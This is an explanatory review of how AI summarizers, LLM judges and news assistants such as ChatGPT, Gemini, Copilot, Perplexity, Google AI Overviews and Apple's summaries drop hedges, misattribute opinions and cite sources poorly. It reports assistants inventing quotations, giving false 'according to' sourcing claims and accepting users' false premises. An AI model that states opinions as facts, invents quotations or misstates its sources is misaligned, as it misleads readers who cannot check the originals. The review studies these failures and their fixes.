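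A metric's results also depend on the evidence it checks claims against. Liu and colleagues used four claim-splitting metrics, FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact, and all four checked claims against outside sources. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on average. These scores are useful for measuring whether claims are true. For the sentence about Lee, though, an outside check would only test whether the risk is low. If it is, a summary that turned Lee's opinion into a fact would lose no points.

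Scoring a summary by its share of correct claims can also hide a serious error. If a summary of METR's October review made ten claims, and nine were correct but the other was "METR confirmed that the risk was low", it would score 0.9, even though the wrong claim is the one most readers would remember.

### What human labels record

Researchers usually test a metric by comparing it with human labels, which shows whether the metric catches hedging errors only if the labels include them. Older sets of error types handled hedges differently. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) grouped modality (words such as "may") with time and place as types of circumstance. *CONFIT* (2021), on dialogue, gave wrong uses of "may", "should" and "could" their own category. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) then merged the types from several datasets into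 four, based on whether the error was in a noun phrase or a predicate and whether it came from inside or outside the source. That scheme would presumably label a dropped "probably" as a predicate error, without separating it from predicate errors unrelated to hedging.

The most useful labels for risk reports come from Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*. They collected 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, and had five models summarize three topics from each. Professional linguists checked the resulting 3,966 sentences and explained every error. Three of the error types correspond closely to losses described in earlier sections:

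- Stating opinion as fact: a summary said that airlines "have forfeited the right to self-regulate", which was the view of one person in the interview.
- Tense or modality error: a summary said that a judge had allowed students to potentially graduate, when the ruling only *could* allow it.
- Mis-referencing: a summary described a current fleet as over budget and overdue, when the source said this of the fleet meant to replace it.

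The first of these is another term for attribution loss. Tang and colleagues also reported that specialized metrics detected every type of error better than LLM-based evaluators did, but those evaluators date from 2024 or earlier.

Later benchmarks have mostly not kept these distinctions. LLM-AggreFact, a collection widely used to rank faithfulness checkers, includes both halves of TofuEval but records only whether the source supports each claim. Its ranking therefore doesn't distinguish a checker that misses opinions stated as fact from one that misses wrong dates. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) prompts its checkers to choose among nine categories, which are similar to FRANK's and include none for lost hedges or missing attribution. The tests of hospital notes and scientific findings described earlier do measure hedging, but they are not part of the general rankings.

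Scores on LLM-AggreFact have been fairly close together. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's success rates on supported and unsupported claims. Qwen3-32B scored 77.6%, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck 77.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77.2%. On TofuEval's interviews, where speakers' opinions matter most, the same three scored 72% to 76%.

More recent models vary widely as checkers. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports an accuracy of 84.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71.3% for GPT-5.4 on the English part of one of its tests. Their F1 scores for marking the exact words at fault were 73.0 and 42.9. Locating a fault matters for hedging, where the fault may be a single missing word. But the test covers factual errors, so the results are weak evidence of how either model would handle a dropped "probably".

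Some of the labels are also wrong. *FaithLens* (2025) cites earlier research which found that 9.1% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled. *FaithLens* uses a cleaned version. Cleaning makes scores easier to trust, but it may remove examples of hedging errors, since people often disagree about them. Agreement among the people who rated certainty for Belem and colleagues was only 0.25 (Krippendorff's α). For faithfulness in general, *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.58. Its annotators had help from three language model agents. One argued for each sentence, one argued against it, and the third reviewed the arguments. Agreement was lower for medical papers (0.46) and meetings (0.50).

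People may also overlook an error when the rest of the summary is good. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if every sentence is, but most benchmarks ask annotators for one verdict on the whole text. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, used five language models to check four such benchmarks sentence by sentence. If annotators followed the strict rule, their verdicts should track the worst sentence. On two benchmarks, the verdicts tracked the average sentence more closely than the worst one with all five models, and on the other two they did so with three of the five.

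The researchers looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the human-approved summaries on one benchmark, 40% on another, and 7% and 14% on the remaining two. An annotator reviewed a sample and agreed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. Recurring problems included overstatement, attribution errors and stray web page text. The sample is small, but it suggests that a checker can score higher on some benchmarks by missing an inflated sentence, because the annotators missed it too. Zhang and colleagues point out that a checker can agree closely with such labels without being strict.

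### LLM judges and their instructions

An LLM judge is given the source, the summary and instructions, and returns a label or a score. It has no fixed definition of faithfulness, so whether it counts a dropped "probably" as an error depends heavily on the instructions. Belem and colleagues asked their judge only which of two texts sounded more certain, which works well for catching dropped hedges but would not reveal a wrong name.

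The judge in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) has broader instructions. It may call a summary faithful only if the source's main claim keeps its original meaning and "epistemic strength", meaning how firmly the source states it. This rule should catch "Lee thinks the risk is low". But the instructions also allow a summary to omit peripheral details, such as the number of researchers, institution names and methodology. In a summary of METR's October review, the institution's name is the attribution, and the methodology includes the reviewers' reliance on Anthropic's own report. The judge could pass a summary that omits both, unless it treats them as more than peripheral.

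Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, replaced the single verdict with a checklist. A language model wrote 30 questions for evaluating summaries, in five groups of six. One group is about certainty. Its questions ask whether the summary

- presents a tentative claim as certain;
- adds confidence or precision that the source doesn't support;
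- reflects probabilities accurately, such as "likely" as opposed to "possible";
- omits hedging language;
- mirrors the source's attribution of claims, without "generalizing to broader consensus";
- turns a hypothesis into an established fact.

Several questions in the other groups overlap with these, and one asks about missing conditions and exceptions. The judge rates every question from 1 to 10. A small neural network, trained on human labels for English texts, then converts the average ratings of the five groups into a verdict.

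The checklist covers dropped hedges more thoroughly than dropped attributions. If a source says "Lee thinks the risk is probably low", at least nine of the questions would apply to a summary that leaves out the hedge ("Lee thinks the risk is low"). When the summary leaves out Lee instead ("The risk is probably low"), only the question about mirroring the source's attribution clearly applies, because the other four attribution questions ask about false attributions. The score for that one question is then averaged with five others.

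Averaging the certainty questions could cause another problem, because four of them describe faults while the two about probabilities and attribution describe good qualities. The paper has the judge rate how far a summary "satisfies" each criterion, which leaves it unclear whether a high rating is always good. Suppose the judge answers literally, giving 10 for a clear yes and 1 for a clear no. A faithful summary would then average (4 × 1 + 2 × 10) ÷ 6 = 4. Dropping a hedge would raise that average, while dropping only the speaker would lower it to 2.5. Rewording all the questions to describe faults would avoid this.

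Sheth and colleagues tested the method on BBC news summaries in eight languages other than English. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 70.1% for a plain request to 74.9% with the checklist and the trained network. With gpt-oss-120b, it rose only from about 74.5% to 74.8%. Human annotators labeled only whether each summary was faithful, so the results can't show whether the certainty questions caught any hedging errors. A checklist like this is still a sensible starting point for risk reports, because its questions directly cover hedges and limits and an evaluator can read the separate ratings before they are averaged.

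### Biases of LLM judges

Some LLM judges mark hedged text down. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers to factual questions and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the answers. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form but only 47.8% with the added phrases. The larger Llama 3 70B fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and the phrasing did not sway human judges. All five LLM judges in the study are now old, and judging an answer is different from judging a summary. But a judge with this bias that had to choose the better of two summaries might prefer the one that dropped "probably", and training a summarizer on its choices would teach it to inflate claims. The AI reviewers in Liao and colleagues' experiment instead gave higher scores to paragraphs with unnecessary qualifications, so the direction of the bias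 seems to depend on the judge and the task.

Judges can also favour writing by other models. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models choose between human and machine summaries of the same text, making more than 94,000 judgements in all. The models rarely chose the human summary, and all but one favoured machine summaries more strongly when they shared less wording with the human ones. The smaller models also tended to prefer whichever summary came first, and the larger ones whichever came last.

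Liu and colleagues got the opposite result with five much larger models, which ranked the human summaries above the machine ones 70% to 95% of the time. The difference may come from model size, or from the instructions. Fang and colleagues asked only for the best summary, while Liu and colleagues had the judges rate informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately before ranking. Liu and colleagues also ignored each model's judgments of its own summaries, which was sensible because Min and colleagues found a systematic bias in how models assess their own work.

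A judge may also rely on its training data instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o mini Wikipedia articles altered to support a false claim, along with one summary that repeated the claim and another that gave the true version. Only the first summary is faithful to the altered article, but the judge scored the second higher in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. The effect is small, but it could matter more for AI risk reports, which often describe models and incidents newer than the judge's training data. If a report contains a surprising result, a judge may score an accurate summary lower than one that changes the result to something more familiar.

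## What audits of AI assistants find in news answers

In most tests of faithfulness, researchers choose the source text. Even in their newsroom test, Hagar and colleagues gave the tools a fixed set of documents. An AI assistant answering a question about the news has to find its own sources first. Several groups have audited assistants by asking them about current events and checking the answers. None of these audits focused on AI news, but people can ask the same products about AI risk reports.

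### Twenty-two broadcasters check the answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of these audits and published it in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

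At the broadcasters, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing (adding a value judgement that the cited source doesn't contain). They found at least one issue in 81% of answers and at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user, in 45%. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

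The table gives the share of answers with significant issues. The last column, calculated from the study's published counts, also includes smaller issues with separating opinion from fact.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Context | Opinion and fact | Opinion and fact, with smaller issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 8% | 27% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 6% | 21% |
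| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 6% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 6% | 24% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% | 6% | 24% |

Gemini raised the averages considerably. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant issue and 18% had a significant sourcing issue. Evaluators found sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to check in 54% of Gemini's answers, such as "according to Radio France" followed by a link to a different outlet, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU thinks Gemini may have used the broadcaster's name because the prompt asked for the broadcaster's sources. If so, the test's wording produced part of the 45%, and Gemini would probably make such claims less often when answering an ordinary question.

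Other citation errors had no obvious connection to the request. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all linked to pages that didn't exist. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The other six included pieces on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found them all bad at citing news.

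The audit's closest measure of attribution loss is whether answers separate opinion from fact. It found a serious problem of this kind in 6% of answers and at least a small one in about a quarter. In 107 of the 176 serious cases, the fault involved the broadcaster's own reporting, which generally names the people whose opinions it carries. For example, Copilot told Czech Radio as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview with a politician. It also gave Radio-Canada the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, though several economists had refuted it.

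Assistants also attributed opinions to the outlets that reported them. Gemini counted the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister. A similar error about the lawsuits against OpenAI would be "the Associated Press says ChatGPT coaches people to hurt themselves", which attributes a claim in Iowa's complaint to a source that sounds more authoritative. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant issue with its accuracy. Perplexity gave the BBC two quotations about a Birmingham strike that appear to be invented.

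The graders had a stake in the results because they were judging how AI companies' products treated their own employers' work. The EBU also uses the findings to argue for more control over that work. Hiding the assistants' names prevented bias against a particular company, but not against AI answers in general. Project teams checked that each significant issue had clear evidence, but the published method describes no similar check on answers marked as clean, so the process was better at removing unfair marks than at finding missed errors.

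Some of the marking was strict, as when the Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to ChatGPT's phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change" because "positive" is a value judgement. Nobody graded human-written answers by the same rules, so the 45% doesn't show how assistants compare with journalists working to a deadline. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and the share with serious confusion of opinion and fact from 1% to 17%. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers. The EBU says the differences may also come from how strictly each broadcaster applied the scale, the language, and the sources available in that language.

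### Whether the assistants have improved

The BBC had run a smaller version of the audit on answers from December 2024. In that first round, 51% of 362 answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% of 237 in the BBC's part of the second round. Serious confusion of opinion and fact fell from 12% to 3%, and serious problems with context fell from 22% to 13%. These drops are too large to be chance if the answers are independent, but the fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be chance.

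The two rounds differed in ways that would bias a comparison in opposite directions. The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which would tend to hide any improvement. But the organizers of the second round had to fix their questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer developing stories, which are hard for assistants to handle. That would make the second round look better.

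No repeat of the international study seems to have appeared in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures. The products tested have since changed. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the test and had moved to GPT-5 by the time the results came out. The 45% is now best read as a record of mid-2025, and the study's list of the ways answers go wrong may be more useful.

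### Same-day news and slightly wrong questions

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without using human graders. For 14 days in February 2026, they turned each day's stories from six regional BBC services into five-option multiple-choice questions. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its narrow lead means little.

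Four systems scored above 90% on events a few hours old, a large advance on earlier tests of this kind, where the best scored 70% to 80%. But multiple-choice questions are a weak test of hedging, because the options are already worded and a chatbot can pick the right figure without expressing how certain it is. When the researchers removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

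The audit also shows why it is hard to tell whether a product's errors come from its summarizing. The researchers classified all 1,497 wrong answers and attributed over 70% to the search step. In 38.8%, the chatbot failed to find relevant content, and in 32.7% it answered from a page on the same topic that reported something different. One question in Hindi was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that put it at 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. That answer may be faithful to the page it came from. In the same way, an assistant asked about METR's October review of misalignment risk could find the November review of automated research instead and summarize it accurately, and better handling of hedges would not fix that mistake.

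Legal and commercial arrangements also affect which pages an assistant can use. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude and GPT-5 almost never did. The BBC restricts AI companies from copying its site, and companies that comply will cite it less. A chatbot that can't access the original report has to rely on someone else's account of it.

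Accuracy fell much further when the questions contained a mistake. The researchers took four days of questions about the United States and Canada and altered one detail in each, such as who had said something. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on well-formed questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Noticing the mistake and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of questions correctly, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly, often because its search had found the right facts anyway.

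People who half remember a risk report will ask questions with false premises, such as "Why did METR credit Anthropic's safeguards for the low risk?" METR gave limited capabilities as the main reason. A chatbot that accepts the premise will write a plausible paragraph about safeguards and confirm the user's mistake.

Chatbots did better in an August 2026 test by the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the test put 30 questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot recognized the falsehood. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports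 that the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

The two tests may disagree because they used different kinds of falsehood. A propaganda claim that has circulated for weeks has usually attracted fact-checks, which a chatbot can find. Suzgun and colleagues invented their false details, so no page existed to correct them. A user's own misunderstanding of what METR concluded is more like an invented detail. NPR had also taken part in the broadcasters' audit, and its favourable result here is some evidence that news organizations don't always reach negative conclusions about AI products.

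### Claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google shows its AI Overviews above ordinary search results, so people read them without choosing to use a chatbot. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 Overviews that appeared. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into 98,020 checkable claims and compared each with the pages its Overview cited.

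The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim, and for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted, so the Overview had stated one side as fact. When two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11%, partly because the researchers couldn't read cited posts on social media and video sites. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather claims were also wrongly counted as unsupported because the forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them.

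The 11% can't be compared directly with the broadcasters' 31% for sourcing, because Xu and colleagues counted claims and the broadcasters counted answers. An average Overview has about 13 claims, and 58% of the Overviews contained at least one that the cited pages didn't support. The standards also differ, since the broadcasters might not have counted a single unsupported detail as a significant issue. Half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports, and technology produced only 86 Overviews, so their study contains little that resembles an AI risk report.

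An error in an Overview is also hard to find again. When the same search produced an Overview twice in a row, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. A reader who notices a missing "alleges" and repeats the search to show someone else will almost certainly see different wording.

### Apple's notification summaries

Notification summaries are much shorter than Overviews. Apple's, released in 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence for recent iPhones, condensed several alerts from one app into a line or two. In November 2024, a summary of alerts from The New York Times included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, but nobody had arrested him. The next month, a summary of BBC alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC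 complained to Apple.

The error about the warrant most resembles a lost qualification in a risk report. A warrant, like a complaint, is a step in a legal process, but the summary presented it as the outcome. The display also misattributed the summaries by showing them under the news outlet's name and icon, so readers would naturally think the BBC had reported Mangione's death.

Apple first promised to make it clearer which text its software had written. In January 2025 it switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps and put those for other apps in italics. It restored news summaries later that year as an option, with a warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning. The known errors are those that users or publishers noticed and made public. No published audit seems to have measured how often the summaries were wrong, before or after the change.

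### Where a lost hedge is counted

Few of these audits have a separate category for a dropped "may". The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published with the broadcasters' study, sorts errors into dozens of types, including 14 for sourcing. Those 14 cover missing sources, irrelevant or unsuitable ones, sources that don't contain the claim, sources that readers can't open, and misleading statements about where information came from. Gemini's unsupported "according to Radio France" belongs to the last group, as an "inaccurate or unverifiable sourcing claim".

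The toolkit divides errors in conveying certainty among several headings. It treats conveying the right level of certainty as part of providing context, and it puts unmarked opinions under the separation of opinion from fact and overly broad claims under accuracy. An over-confident tone comes under "operational issues", which the journalists' rating scale didn't include. The broadcasters' study therefore discusses over-confidence at length but gives no rate for it. The closest figure is the 0.5% of questions that the assistants refused to answer, but a refusal is a much blunter signal of uncertainty than a hedge.

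The study includes two examples of assistants misreporting the uncertainty in a forecast. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the United States Geological Survey forecast a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the agency had estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000", which kept the attribution and a hedge but dropped the probability. Perplexity told Italy's Rai that the figures had not been officially confirmed, which made the forecast sound like a count awaiting confirmation. The EBU treats both as problems of context.

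Leaving out a scope condition can greatly distort a statistic even when the underlying counts are correct. ChatGPT told VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. The researchers had recorded 219 events but studied only 29 in detail, so the share was 86% of those studied. The toolkit also lists this error under context, but it lists a similar one, in which ChatGPT applied a British count of bird flu cases to the whole of Europe, under accuracy.

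The audit of Google's Overviews leaves out many hedged statements. The model that splits each Overview into claims is instructed to skip anything speculative, such as "The company may benefit in the future," and to keep phrases such as "John Smith said" where they matter to the meaning. But the checker has no label for a claim that omits who said it or is stated with more certainty than in the source.

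Xu and colleagues probably counted some inflated claims as supported. One Overview said that the 2026 Oscars ceremony was scheduled to end at around 10:30 p.m., but the cited pages gave that time only for the 2025 ceremony and said how long the show usually runs. The researchers labelled the claim "vague", which counts as consistent with the sources. By the same standard, an Overview could apply a safety finding about one version of a model to the next version and still count as supported.

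## What reduces the losses

The simplest way to preserve hedging is to tell the model to keep it. Instructions reduce the losses, as do some changes to how a model builds its summary, but no remedy researchers have measured comes close to eliminating the losses. None of the experiments used AI risk reports.

### Asking for the right thing

Belem and colleagues asked models to rewrite scientific findings and added instructions cumulatively, first to keep the meaning intact, then to add nothing unsupported, and finally to leave the certainty of the original unchanged. With all three instructions, the share of news rewrites whose certainty shifted fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, averaged over five models. For paraphrases, it fell from 50.6% to 40.1%.

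In paraphrases, instructions about meaning and unsupported content lowered the share of outputs that became firmer only from 26.7% to 24.6%. Mentioning certainty brought it down to 19.4%. The share that became softer changed little, from about 24% to 21%, so the models then raised certainty about as often as they lowered it. This balance helps someone who reads hundreds of summaries, because the errors no longer lean one way, but it does little for someone who reads only one. About 40% of the rewrites still shifted in certainty, though that figure includes slight shifts and some mistakes by the judge.

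In a test on hospital notes, Du and colleagues gave the models a single longer instruction to rely only on the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep hedged statements hedged. The table gives the share of diagnoses retained in the summaries that kept their original level of certainty, before and after this change.

| Model | Summary for clinicians | Version for patients |
|---|---|---|
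| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% → 63% | 34% → 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% → 63% | 39% → 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% → 56% | 38% → 48% |

The rule-based count behind these figures may misread negations, so the gains are more trustworthy than the levels. The guarded summaries also mentioned more of the diagnoses. Claude's clinician summaries went from 55% to 68%, and the share of all source diagnoses reported with the right level of certainty rose from 24% (0.55 × 0.43) to 42% (0.68 × 0.63). Some of this gain may come from length, since a longer summary has more room for hedges. Added hedging stayed at about 2% or less, so the models did not overcompensate. The patient versions gained less, which is unfortunate because patients are least able to check the evidence. A plain-language summary of a risk report for the public would probably have the same problem.

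A general instruction to be accurate is less reliable. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a simple request for a summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The share of medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 46% to 87% for DeepSeek and from 65% to 80% for ChatGPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with a drop from 31% to 24%. A third prompt telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no detectable difference overall.

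Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that asking a model to avoid inaccuracies may backfire, much as trying not to think of a pink elephant makes people think of one, though they say this remains to be tested. A simpler explanation seems at least as worth testing. The request never mentioned scope, so a model could treat "the drug is effective" as an accurate summary of a trial in which the drug worked. The confidence interval also comes close to 1, and the experiment used only one wording of the request, so the result is better evidence that the request doesn't help than that it makes summaries worse.

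Instructions seem to work when they name what the summary should keep. In the Wikipedia test described earlier, an instruction to state who says what earned full marks. For a risk report, a similar instruction would be to name the speaker of every claim, keep words such as "may" and "best guess" at their original strength, and keep the date and the models tested. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers make their systems report results in the past tense, but they did not test this. Vaguer demands for rigour can also make summaries too cautious, as when GPT-6 Astra added doubts that the original text didn't support.

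### The argument over temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0, the model always picks the word it gives the highest probability. At 1, it samples from all its options in proportion to their probability. Most chat apps don't let users change the setting, but developers can.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for important summaries. They found that summaries generated at 0 were "76% less likely" to contain a broad conclusion than those generated at 0.7. The 76% is a reduction in odds, since their regression coefficient of −1.432 gives an odds ratio of e^−1.432 ≈ 0.24. If half the summaries at 0.7 had a broad conclusion, about 19% would at 0. The effect is large, but it rests on only 400 of the 4,300 abstract summaries.

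Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty, with more inflation at 0 than at 1. The overall rise in distortion ranged from 9% to 20% across models and was largest for Llama 3.3.

Both results could be right, because Peters and Chin-Yee measured scope while Belem and colleagues measured certainty. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that vitamin D and exercise "significantly reduced" abdominal fat, it inflated certainty, but a past-tense claim would not count as a present-tense generalization. If a model's most probable way of reporting a result is a plain past-tense statement, lowering the temperature will produce fewer broad claims and more unhedged ones.

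That explanation is a guess, and the studies differ in other ways that could matter. One asked for summaries of abstracts and the other for rewrites of single sentences. They also used different models and compared a temperature of 0 with different settings. An experiment that scored the same summaries for both scope and certainty would answer most of the question.

Other evidence suggests that temperature matters less than either result implies. Liu and colleagues generated summaries at 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and people's summaries kept their advantage on faithfulness throughout. Replacing detailed instructions with a minimal one made a visible difference, raising the human win rate from 68% to 74%. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper,

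 scored models' answers by their similarity to a reference text, and in that paper most models' scores moved by no more than 0.02 between 0 and 1. The exception was an older model, Falcon-7B, which dropped from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. Scores like these would hardly register a lost "may", though. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano made 62 detectable errors when rewriting personal documents at temperature 0 and 45 at temperature 1, but the counts varied so much between documents that the difference may be noise.

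Du and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature 0 and still found that models often dropped hedges, so a low temperature clearly does not solve the problem. Its most certain advantage is that someone who finds an error can usually reproduce it. Developers who want summaries to keep hedges should test both a low and a higher temperature on the model they use.

### Summarizing in stages

Cunningham and colleagues found a speaking-order bias in summaries of parliamentary debates. An instruction to give all speakers equal attention did not remove it, and GPT-5 represented every speaker less well with the instruction than without it. On the paper's fitted curve, GPT-5's score for a speaker halfway through the debate was 0.28 with the instruction and 0.42 without it.

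Changing the procedure worked better. In the staged versions, the model first summarized each speech in a fixed form with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotations. It then either combined these forms directly, or first wrote separate summaries of all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals and combined those. The table gives the predicted scores for the first, middle and last speakers, calculated from the paper's coefficients.

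| Model | One step | Speech by speech | Speech by speech, then by theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
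| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

When staging includes sorting by theme, the scores even out across speakers for every model. Without that step, the two small models favoured the last speaker far more than they did before staging, so the paper's conclusion that staging consistently reduces the bias holds for them only with the theme step. Scores can even out without the summaries becoming more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 represented the middle speakers noticeably better, but Claude Haiku 4.5's scores evened out mostly because it represented the first speaker worse. Staging did not remove the penalty for speakers of less common languages.

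An assistant summarizing ten articles about one incident could work the same way, filling in a form for each article and then combining the forms. But each stage is another rewrite that can make claims firmer, as with the X-ray sentences, or remove disagreements, as with the film reviews. Carrying exact quotations from stage to stage, as the parliamentary form does, might preserve a phrase like "best guess", but nobody has measured whether it does.

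### Linking sentences to their evidence

NotebookLM had a lower error rate in the TikTok test, which Hagar and colleagues attribute to its citations. The comparison can't show that citations were the cause because the tools also run on different models and handle documents differently, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. They also write that the choice of tool matters more than prompt engineering, but they didn't test any instructions designed to prevent errors.

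*Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of summarizing documents with GPT-3.5 in 2023. In one, the model summarized whole documents freely. In the other, a separate program picked out the most important sentences and the model only rewrote them as a readable paragraph. Software matched each summary sentence to possible supporting sentences, and analysts judged the matches. The rewritten extracts were easier to trace to their sources. Analysts found full support for at least 74% of the sentences in these extracts for news and cyber threat reports, and 58.9% for posts and articles about disasters. Both kinds of summary overlapped about equally with human-written ones.

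The test favoured the extracts somewhat, because the software looked for support only in the extract, which was often about five sentences long. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that selects passages before writing can omit a qualifier. An extract from METR's October review, for example, could include the finding that the risk was low but miss the sentence giving limited capabilities as the reason.

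More recent systems build links to the source into the summary. *sui-1* (2026) presents a model trained to write long summaries with in-text citations to the source. The model scored 84.2% overall, against 89.1% for a stronger reference model. *LAQuer* (2025) lets a reader select any part of a summary and find the passage behind it, which suits hedging well because the reader can check a single doubtful word. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) traces each sentence of a clinical summary to its source using the model's attention weights, which record how much each source word influenced the output. The method needs no retraining and flags sentences with weak links to the source.

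A flag of that kind would probably miss a lost hedge, because a model that turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" is still drawing on the right source sentence, and the link may be strong. Citations make the error easy to find for a reader who follows them, but they don't prevent it.

### Correcting drafts and training models

Another approach is to let the model write freely and have software correct the result. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a system that splits a summary into at most ten claims and checks each one. It edits a claim only when the evidence against it passes a threshold, and then changes as little as possible. This is sensible for factual errors, but "Lee thinks the risk is probably low" doesn't contradict "the risk is low", so a system that corrects only contradicted claims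 would leave the firmer sentence in place. To catch it, the system would have to check whether the source entails each claim.

Corrections can also introduce errors. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) presents a system that blanks out unfaithful passages and rewrites them, but warns that the system may miss unsupported claims or add new mistakes. The review of training-free methods also notes that a reviser can replace a correct clause while fixing the one beside it.

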